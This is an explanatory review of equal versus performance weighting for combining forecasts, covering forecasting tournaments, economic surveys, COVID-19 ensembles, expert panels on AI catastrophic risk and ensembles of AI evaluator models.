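When forecasters have no track record, an analyst can weight them by other signs of skill. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, most of which used such weights. One rule gave more weight to people with narrow ranges around their best estimates, and another to people who revised their answers after discussion. Others used quiz scores, the length of people's comments, or the number of distinct reasons they gave.

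The researchers tested the rules on 155 questions from their own tournament groups and on 25 published social science findings, for which 25 participants judged whether a repeat of the study would succeed. They also tested a few of the rules on random groups of ten forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, using 304 events. The other rules needed ranges, which these forecasters had not given.

The rules differed very little. Average Brier scores ran from 0.09 to 0.10 on the tournament questions and from 0.11 to 0.15 on the published findings. The simple average was among the worst on at least two of the four measures in each dataset, while rules based on the width of ranges did fairly well. The rule that rewarded revisions came first on one measure for the published findings and near the bottom on the others. Quiz scores did not help enough to clearly justify the extra work for participants.

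The most consistently successful method gave every forecaster equal weight, then moved the average away from 50%. With the setting used for the published findings, an average of 60% becomes 77% and an average of 70% becomes 94%. The researchers chose this setting using the same answers they scored it on, which makes its results look better. The method also works only when the average is usually on the correct side of 50%, as it was on more than 84% of these questions.

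Width-based weights may succeed for the same reason. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so someone whose best estimate is 0.95 has little room for a wide range. Giving more weight to narrow ranges therefore tends to favour extreme estimates. This would explain how such weights could help in the tournament data even though the earlier analysis of those groups found that people with narrower ranges were not significantly more accurate.

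### Economic surveys

Long before the forecast combination puzzle had a name, economists had noticed that simple averages performed well. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes a 1982 competition on 1,001 economic series in which the simple average did better than the one other kind of combination the organisers tried.

The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters provides a long record for testing weights. Every quarter, forecasters from finance and academia assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation and economic growth. Budescu and Chen applied contribution weights to the forecasts from 1999 to 2011, when about 47 people forecast in a typical quarter. They set each year's weights using data from all the earlier years.

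For inflation, the equal pool had a penalty of 0.84 and the contribution-weighted pool had 0.78, about 7% lower. Dividing the probability equally among the seven ranges would have scored 0.86, so the equal pool contained very little information. For growth, the pools scored 0.93 and 0.91, both worse than an equal division would have scored. Nearly all the forecasters were wrong at the same time, so no set of positive weights could have helped much.

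An equal average of the six highest contributors did better still on inflation, with a penalty of 0.75. Equal weights beat contribution weights in groups of fewer than 16 people. With fewer than three, both did worse than the whole panel. This is consistent with using scores to choose a group and then weighting its members equally. But Budescu and Chen found the best group size by trying every size on the same data, so a forecaster choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

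Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, used later data from the same survey and got a worse result for performance weights. Their test covers 57 quarters of year-ahead inflation forecasts by the 16 most regular participants, after a training period from 2000 to mid-2010. They cite Genre and colleagues (2013), who also studied these forecasts, for the view that equal weighting is hard to beat.

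The first measure below is the typical error of the central forecast relative to equal weighting, so lower is better. The second is the total advantage in logarithmic score over equal weighting across all quarters, so higher is better.

| Method | Relative error | Logarithmic score advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for whoever responded | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equal weights, with each missing forecast replaced by that person's last one | 1.03 | −8.5 |
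| Weights inversely proportional to past squared error | 1.13 | −0.9 |
| Johnson and colleagues' method | 0.92 to 0.93 | 32 to 33 |

Weights based on past errors made the central forecast 13% less accurate than equal weights did, while the logarithmic scores were nearly the same.

The method that did best accounts for forecasters coming and going, a problem peculiar to surveys. More than 130 people have taken part since the survey began, and many skip rounds or disappear for years. If a pessimist misses one quarter, the equal average becomes more optimistic even though nobody has changed their mind. Johnson and colleagues use the forecasts they did receive to estimate what each absent person would have forecast. When someone leaves, most of that person's influence passes to the forecasters who usually agreed with them.

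An advantage of 33 over 57 quarters is large. It means the method typically assigned about 1.8 times as much probability density to the inflation rate that occurred. Most of the advantage came during the COVID-19 pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed, and the method fell behind for a while in the middle of the period.

This is not clear evidence for unequal weights, however. The method adds a constant to the weighted forecasts, and its weights need not be positive or sum to one. It can therefore correct for a tendency of the whole panel to forecast too low, which no linear pool can do. This correction would have been especially valuable when inflation surged.

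The two studies of the survey used different periods, scores and weighting rules, so they do not contradict each other outright. The difference in weighting rules is particularly important because contribution weights are based on how each forecaster compares with the crowd on the same questions, while weights based on past errors can be higher just because a forecaster skipped the hardest quarters.

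### Epidemics

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) compared equal and performance weights for forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. Each month from January to June 2021, they collected forecasts of one week's cases and one week's deaths, two or three weeks ahead. The forecasts came from 46 computer models and from 391 people on two public forecasting websites. The researchers built one ensemble from the models, one from the people, and one from both.

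The researchers combined the forecasts by quantile averaging and chose the weights that would have given the best average score on earlier months. The score approximates the continuous ranked probability score. Missing forecasts were a serious problem, since a typical person had skipped 71% of the forecasts by the deadline and a typical model 34%. The researchers filled the gaps with estimates based on other forecasters' predictions. One version left out anyone who had not forecast in the current month, and another included everyone who had ever taken part.

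The table shows how performance weights did compared with equal weights.

| Who is included | Target | Computer models | People | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecasters | Cases | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Current forecasters | Deaths | Better | Worse | Similar |
| Everyone | Cases | Better | Better | Worse |
| Everyone | Deaths | Worse | Better | Better |

The results show no clear pattern, as one would expect with at most six outcomes per row. Even in the last month, the researchers had only ten earlier outcomes from which to set the weights, and the version that included everyone could involve more than 400 weights. If they used the same weights for cases and deaths, as the description suggests, errors in cases would also have dominated the choice of weights, because weekly cases far outnumbered deaths. McAndrew and colleagues call their results exploratory and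 consider the choice between equal and performance weights still open for mixed ensembles.

### Why weights help in some settings and hurt in others

The length of the record explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues used 25 practice questions to pick the 20 highest contributors from 105 trained individuals. Those 20 had a Brier penalty of about 0.09 on 36 other questions, about half the 0.19 for equal weighting of the whole group over the year. The two figures cover different questions, however. Most expert panels ask fewer than 25 questions, but asking that many is possible.

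A long record can contain less information than its length suggests if the forecast periods overlap. In a quarterly survey of year-ahead inflation, each period shares nine months with the next, so one unexpected rise in energy prices can throw off four forecasts in a row. Ten years of quarterly forecasts may therefore provide little more than ten separate tests. Johnson and colleagues had about that much data before their evaluation began, and weights based on past errors still performed worse than equal weights.

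For performance weighting to help, forecasters also have to differ in skill. Thousands of volunteers with very different knowledge and effort took part in the tournament, and the best were far better than the average. Professional economists, by contrast, read the same statistics and tend to make the same mistakes. Johnson and colleagues found that the economists' errors were strongly correlated, which limits the gain from even perfect weights.

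Performance weighting also requires skill to carry over to later questions. In the survey of inflation forecasts, 31% of people had positive contributions in more than 80% of the quarters, and 36% had them in fewer than 20%. If contributions were pure luck from quarter to quarter, few people would be in either group. Some of this persistence may come from the calculation itself, because the contribution used to set each weight is an average over all the earlier years. A minority changed markedly, and some who began well became worse than the crowd.

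Among professionals answering the same economic survey, skill at forecasting one quantity was a poor guide to skill at another. Budescu and Chen compared each person's contributions on inflation and growth, and 59% had the same sign on both, when chance alone would give about half. On the public website, contributions in politics, policy and military affairs were more closely related. Tournament weights benefit from the similarity between next month's questions and last month's. A panel that sets weights on fish catches and applies them to the effects of invasive species relies on skill carrying over between much less similar subjects.

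Missing forecasts distort weights most when the weights are based on raw scores. Suppose one person answers only easy questions and has an average penalty of 0.1, the same as the crowd on those questions. Another answers only hard questions and has an average penalty of 0.4, where the crowd has 0.5. Weights inversely proportional to the penalty give the first person 80% and the second 20%, although only the second did better than the crowd. Comparing each person with others on the same questions, as contribution weights do, avoids this problem. Another remedy is to fill in the missing forecasts. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that this also makes the exact weights matter less, because the filled-in forecasts resemble one another and people with many gaps become nearly interchangeable.

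## How should a panel on AI risk weight its experts?

Panels on AI risk ask some questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how well the best AI model will do on a mathematics test by the end of the year. Analysts could score experts' answers to these as they score forecasts in tournaments. But the panels exist mainly to estimate the chance of large-scale harm, and there are almost no outcomes to score those estimates against. The main panels so far have weighted their members equally. For catastrophic risks, the available data give little reason to weight them unequally, except to screen out experts who plainly misread or misjudge the questions.

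### Panels that report medians

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two of the largest panels. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a total of 339 experts.

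For both panels, the Forecasting Research Institute mainly reports the median answer of each group. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the LEAP survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

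A median treats every expert equally, but it can give a different result from an equal-weight linear pool, which averages their probabilities. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the linear pool is 1.09%. The median would still be 0.1% if the tenth expert said 90%. Using the median therefore protects the result from one careless answer, but it also discards a warning from a single expert.

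Reporting superforecasters' forecasts separately is a mild form of performance weighting, but they earned their status in tournaments where most questions were about geopolitics, not AI.

LEAP's experts disagree widely, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in their forecasts to differences between experts. The variance of a linear pool is the average variance of the experts' own distributions plus the variance of their means. If the two parts are equal, giving all the weight to one typical expert would halve the pool's variance and reduce its standard deviation by 29%, whether or not that expert was right.

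### Panels that turn test scores into risks

Other panels translate AI models' test scores into estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully create and deploy malware with an AI model that could solve a given exercise. The assumed chance without AI was 25%. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question. The researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misread the question and took unweighted averages of the rest.

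Those averages hide a disagreement between two groups of experts, who had discussed the exercises separately. On the fourth of the five exercises, three members of one group ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, and two members of the other both ended at 33%. The equal average is 48%, which none of them had given. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought the exercises were too unlike real malware development to matter much.

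Discussion had also brought the estimates within each group closer together. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55%. The five answers were therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five, and giving all the weight to one expert would have meant choosing one group's reasoning.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 experts for a larger study, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave up to 50 estimates in private, discussed them with the others, and then revised them, as in the Great Barrier Reef study. The estimates covered the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. A computer then repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal chances, and combined that expert's figures into a total risk. This produced an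 equal linear pool of nine complete risk estimates.

Multiplying each expert's own figures before averaging across experts can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose an attack requires two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each step 90%. Their chances for the whole attack are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging the experts' figures for each step first gives 50% per step and only 25% for the attack.

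The nine experts differed most on quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues calculated one score for each expert, the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far they were from the group average. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. A high score means the expert was less confident when others disagreed. Weighting experts by this score would penalise a confident dissenter, even one who was right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the procedure behind this study, uses simple calibration exercises only to prepare the experts and still gives everyone the same weight.

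Panels on biological risk have also used medians. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

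Fields close to AI risk already use performance weights. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists them among the standard tools for high-stakes expert elicitation. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) weights cybersecurity experts with the classical model, using seed items such as the number of new types of ransomware in the past year. A panel on AI and cyberattacks could therefore write similar seed items.

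### Who has been right about AI so far?

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

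| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Weights proportional to likelihood, as in Cooke's coin example, would give the domain experts about 65 times the weight of the superforecasters. But unexpectedly fast progress explains all four results, so they are far from independent tests.

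On climate technology, the superforecasters did better. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50. The true cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and pooling the participants mattered far more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

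Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the benchmark behind the cyber risk estimates. Good forecasts of test scores did not guarantee good forecasts of AI's effects. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

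Forecasters made the opposite error about a biology experiment. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

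| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

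Experts had made the reverse mistake on the written test. Most participants in the earlier biorisk study expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Seed items about written tests would tend to favour experts who expect rapid progress, while items about laboratory trials would tend to favour those who doubt that AI helps much in practice. An analyst could therefore raise or lower the panel's risk estimate by choosing different seed items.

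### Does short-term accuracy predict anything about catastrophe?

Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Moderate performance weights would therefore hardly change the tournament's long-term risk estimates. Giving most of the weight to one or two people could change them a great deal, but mostly by chance.

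A panel can sometimes judge the value of short-term accuracy before the long-term outcomes are known. If forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions give the same spread of answers to a long-term question as those who were inaccurate, the two groups' average scores on it will be the same whatever happens. Suppose half of each group gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other half 10%. Each group will have an average Brier penalty of 0.01 if the catastrophe does not happen and 1.79 if it does. To the extent that the tournament's participants fit this pattern, selecting the accurate ones would not improve the average score on long-term risks.

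However, the data cannot rule out a weak relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck in the short-term scores also makes any real correlation look weaker. If luck accounted for half the variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. The scores combine AI with climate and other subjects, and four closely related AI questions are too few to test AI separately.

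Parry and colleagues made a similar comparison using 12 scored questions about the biology trial. They asked forecasters for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% for all 77 forecasters and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate. Among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the medians fell to 0.2% and 0.10%.

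Selecting the 15 reduced the estimate by 40%. But the middle half of the selected group's answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference, so selecting forecasters by score did little to resolve the disagreement. All 12 questions also concerned a single trial, so forecasters who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them.

LEAP should provide more evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

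### Few outcomes, and rare ones

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what the field lacks. They note that the catastrophes being modeled have not happened and that records of near misses are poor. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are also scarce. Generalist forecasters might partly replace them, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

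Even when many questions resolve, small differences in skill take a long time to detect. Suppose two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.02, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when

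n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

Even then, the better forecaster has only about a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant lead, because the observed gap will be smaller than 0.02 about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 441 questions.

| Independent questions | Chance that the worse forecaster scores better | Chance of a significant lead for the better one |
|---|---|---|
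| 10 | 34% | 6% |
| 38 | 21% | 13% |
| 100 | 9% | 27% |
| 216 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 441 | 0.3% | 80% |

Larger gaps are much easier to find. With the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.10 would reach the threshold after about nine questions.

AI questions are also less independent than the table assumes, because one advance can raise the scores on many benchmarks. If the differences in score on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions would give no more information than ten independent ones, and the gap of 0.02 could never reach the threshold.

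Rare outcomes make it harder to tell which expert is more accurate. Suppose one expert gives each of several independent events a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. Each event that fails to happen favours the first expert by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, so it takes 29 non-events to favour that expert by 20 to 1. If the second expert says 1% instead, it takes about 330.

A short test can also favor experts who underestimate unlikely events. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. An expert who said 0% every time would then get a perfect score and beat an expert who correctly said 5%. A milder version of this problem occurred in the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

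### Questions that resolve quickly

AI benchmarks provide many seed items that can be scored quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. A forecast of that score would have tested an expert's expectations about the speed of progress, but not about harm. Models have now nearly solved the test, so it can supply few more seed items.

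AI progress can even make a question outdated while experts are still answering it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR, the organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that had information that earlier respondents lacked.

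Questions with distant deadlines create a different bias. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The question resolved early only because the event happened; otherwise the panel would have had to wait until 2040.

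An analyst who scores only the questions resolved so far will favour experts who give high probabilities, because a question can resolve early if the event happens but otherwise stays open until its deadline. Suppose five of ten events will happen by their deadline, two of them early. An expert who gives each event a 90% chance has an average penalty of 0.02 on the two early events, while an expert who says 50% has a penalty of 0.5. Once all ten deadlines have passed, the average penalties are 0.82 and 0.5, so the second expert has the better score. The analyst can avoid this bias by scoring questions only after their deadlines.

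Some questions have no answer independent of the panel. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so the question tests how well members predict one another's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics objected to how it presented a question of this type.

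Experts at AI companies are another difficulty, because an employee who has seen an unreleased model's test scores can predict them almost perfectly without having good judgment about risk. The employee's company may also decide when the results come out. Leaving these experts out would deprive the panel of knowledge that few others have, so the analyst could instead score them only on results from other companies or from independent trials.

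Figures on actual harm would make better seed items. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and LEAP's experts have forecast the 2026 figure. Their median forecast is $25 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid, so analysts cannot properly score either number until they know which condition held. They could score an unconditional forecast as soon as the FBI publishes the 2026 total.

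Trials that measure how much AI helps people are another good source of scored questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes recording predictions before such trials in cybersecurity. The trials produce results soon and test the link between AI capability and practical help. But they are expensive, and at 12 scored questions each, it would take 18 of them to reach 216 questions, even if the questions within each trial were independent.

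### How weights change a small risk

When experts' risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the weights can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The table shows the linear pool of two experts' estimates, where one gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the other gives it a 10% chance.

| Weight on the expert who says 10% | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
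| 0.5 | 5.05% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% |

Giving the higher estimate a weight of 0.01 instead of zero doubles the pooled risk. A single surprise on a ten-item test can swap two experts' classical-model weights of 0.83 and 0.17, which would move the pooled risk from 1.8% to 8.3%.

The result also depends on the pooling rule. Some analysts average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. With equal weights, this gives 1.04% instead of 5.05%, because it treats 1% as roughly midway between 0.1% and 10%. A panel that announces equal weights without naming its pooling rule could therefore still report either figure.

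### Equal weights, performance weights or both?

The best argument for equal weights on catastrophic risks is that nobody yet has scores that would justify unequal ones. Equal weights also protect the panel's legitimacy. Jackson and colleagues note that when regulators use a risk model to set a threshold, its legitimacy depends partly on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. An expert who lost influence because the analyst tested the panel on benchmarks rather than laboratory trials could reasonably complain.

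Equal weighting still lets whoever chooses the members influence the result. In the malware pilot, three experts gave high estimates and two gave low ones, for an average of 48%. With two high estimates and three low ones, the average would have been about 43%. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks as low, so a panel with many developers' employees could also lean toward low estimates.

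Performance weights would limit the influence of people who are bad at this kind of task, and testing the experts need not take much extra work. Ten seed items would add about a fifth to the 50 estimates the cyber experts were asked for. Excluding two of the pilot's experts, for faults in their answers that emerged only after the workshop, in effect gave them a weight of zero. A test of understanding, with a pass mark fixed in advance, would make such exclusions easier to defend.

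The case for performance weights is stronger when the target questions closely resemble the scored ones. A panel that forecasts cybercrime losses every year could reasonably weight its members by the accuracy of their earlier forecasts, with shrinkage or a cap on the weights while the record is short. That record would not justify using the same weights for a question about human extinction.

Neither weighting scheme prevents experts from gaming it. Under performance weighting, an expert can answer the seed items honestly, earn a high weight, and then exaggerate on a target question that nobody can score for decades. In an equally weighted panel of ten, an expert who raises an answer from 10% to 50% raises the pooled risk by 4 percentage points. If that expert has a weight of 0.65, as the top expert in the Great Lakes panel had, the same change raises it by 26 points. Using the median limits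 this influence, because changing one answer can move the median no further than the neighbouring answers.

Whichever weighting scheme a panel uses, it needs a separate way to preserve minority warnings. Performance weighting can give a dissenter zero weight, and an expert who took the danger seriously will often score worse on a short test of rare events. Equal weighting keeps the warning but dilutes it, while a median may not reflect it at all. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting risk thresholds may call for upper-bound estimates, which a central estimate does not provide. A panel can preserve these warnings by publishing every member's answer and reasons, anonymously if necessary, along with the share of members whose estimates exceed levels such as 1% and 10%.

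For catastrophic risks, a panel could sensibly name the equal linear pool as its main result in advance and publish a performance-weighted pool as a check. It should fix the seed items and the weighting rule before anyone sees the target answers, so that the analyst can't choose whichever result looks better. Publishing both pools also shows whether the weights affect the decision. With the two experts who say 0.1% and 10%, the pooled risk stays above 1% unless the higher estimate has a weight below about 0.09, so a regulator with a 1% limit would reach the same decision under most weightings. With a 5% limit, the equally weighted risk of 5.05% is just over the limit, and a slight shift in weight toward the lower estimate would reverse the decision.

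## How should an ensemble of AI evaluators weight its members?

In an evaluator ensemble, several AI models judge the same item and an analyst combines their judgments. The item might be an answer to grade, a possibly harmful output or an event to forecast. When labelled examples are plentiful, performance weights can beat equal weights, and most of the gain comes from removing weak judges. But AI models share so many errors that even a large ensemble provides only as much information as a few independent judges.

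*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of AI evaluators for a safety test. Seven AI models responded to 500 prompts that involve a risk to a child, such as a request for help impersonating a trusted adult. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the combined rating determines whether the response is acceptable. The models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%.

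Labelled items, whose correct verdict comes from people or a known answer, serve as seed items. A human panel answers a few dozen at most, but AI judges can grade thousands, and an analyst can rerun them cheaply. The labelled items can also come from the same stream of outputs as the items to be judged. But labels that require experts are still scarce. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that two widely used test sets contain only 80 prompts and 360 dialogues. Developers also replace their models often, so weights that suit one version may not suit the next.

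### From majority vote to log-odds weights

Majority vote gives each judge one vote, and the plain mean does the same for ratings and probabilities. Both are forms of equal weighting. The simplest performance weights are proportional to each judge's accuracy on labelled items. Log-odds weights are a better choice in theory:

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

To choose between two answers, an ensemble can give each judge i the weight ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the judge's accuracy, and pick the answer with the larger total weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) states that no other rule is right more often if the judges err independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. A judge with 50% accuracy gets no weight. A judge with 30% accuracy gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer, and it is as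 useful as a judge with 70% accuracy. For K possible answers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the weight ln((K − 1)pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), which is zero for a judge who guesses at random.

Suppose three independent judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. A majority vote is right if all three judges are right (probability 0.441), if the best judge and exactly one other are right (0.378), or if only the two weaker judges are right (0.049), for a total of 86.8%. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy gives weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The best judge then outweighs the other two together, so the ensemble's verdict always matches that judge's and is right 90% of the time.

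If the best judge's accuracy is 0.8 instead, its weight is only 1.39, so the two weaker judges can outvote it and every verdict is the same as under majority vote. The weights change verdicts only when the best judge's accuracy is above about 0.845.

Weights proportional to accuracy would change nothing in either case, because 0.9 is less than 0.7 + 0.7. The same is true of any three judges who all do better than chance on a two-way choice.

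### How many labels do the weights need?

Ten labels are too few to reliably distinguish a judge with 0.9 accuracy from one with 0.7. On ten labels, the 0.7 judge scores at least as high as the 0.9 judge about 19% of the time. If the panel has two judges with 0.7 accuracy, the chance that at least one of them scores at least as high as the 0.9 judge is 31%.

The table shows how much worse this makes the results. The last column uses log-odds weights estimated from ten labels, after adding one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record. Li makes the same adjustment, which prevents a perfect score from producing an infinite weight.

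| Judges' accuracies | Majority vote | Log-odds weights, accuracies known | Log-odds weights from ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 86.8% | 90.0% | 87% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 82.6% | 82.6% | 78% |

With ten labels, estimated weights achieve almost none of the possible gain in the first panel and lose more than four points in the second. As with human forecasters, estimated weights help only if the members differ enough to outweigh the estimation error.

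With 100 labels, the judge with 0.9 would almost always rank first, but detecting smaller gaps takes far more labels. An analyst needs about 1,000 labels for a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between accuracies of 72% and 68% if the judges err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about 600 are enough, because mistakes that both judges make cancel out in the comparison.

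Errors in the labels also hide differences between good judges. When a second parent relabelled some of the responses in the child-safety test, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. If the parents err independently and equally often, a perfect judge would match one parent's labels only about 87% of the time.

### Nine judges worth two votes

The formula given earlier for human experts with shared errors applies to AI judges too. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more such judges cannot raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

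Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlations among nine models from seven families. The judges classified 1,000 items from each of three datasets on reasoning about short texts, with 100 human labels per item. They also chose the better answer in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the other three datasets, they were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5.

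The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The last row is Kohli's prediction for judges with the same individual error patterns who err independently on items of similar difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
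| Majority vote of independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Agreement among the judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On MNLI, they were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

The accuracy weights in this test were hardly a fair trial of performance weighting, though Kohli concludes that better weights cannot solve the problem. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so any five judges outweigh the other four, and the weights can never overturn a five-to-four majority. Putting all the weight on the best judge is also performance weighting, and it beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four datasets. Kohli identified that judge on the same items used to score it, but with 1,000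 items luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

Some of the shared errors on MNLI may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text, since at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only two independent judges on RewardBench, which has definite answers.

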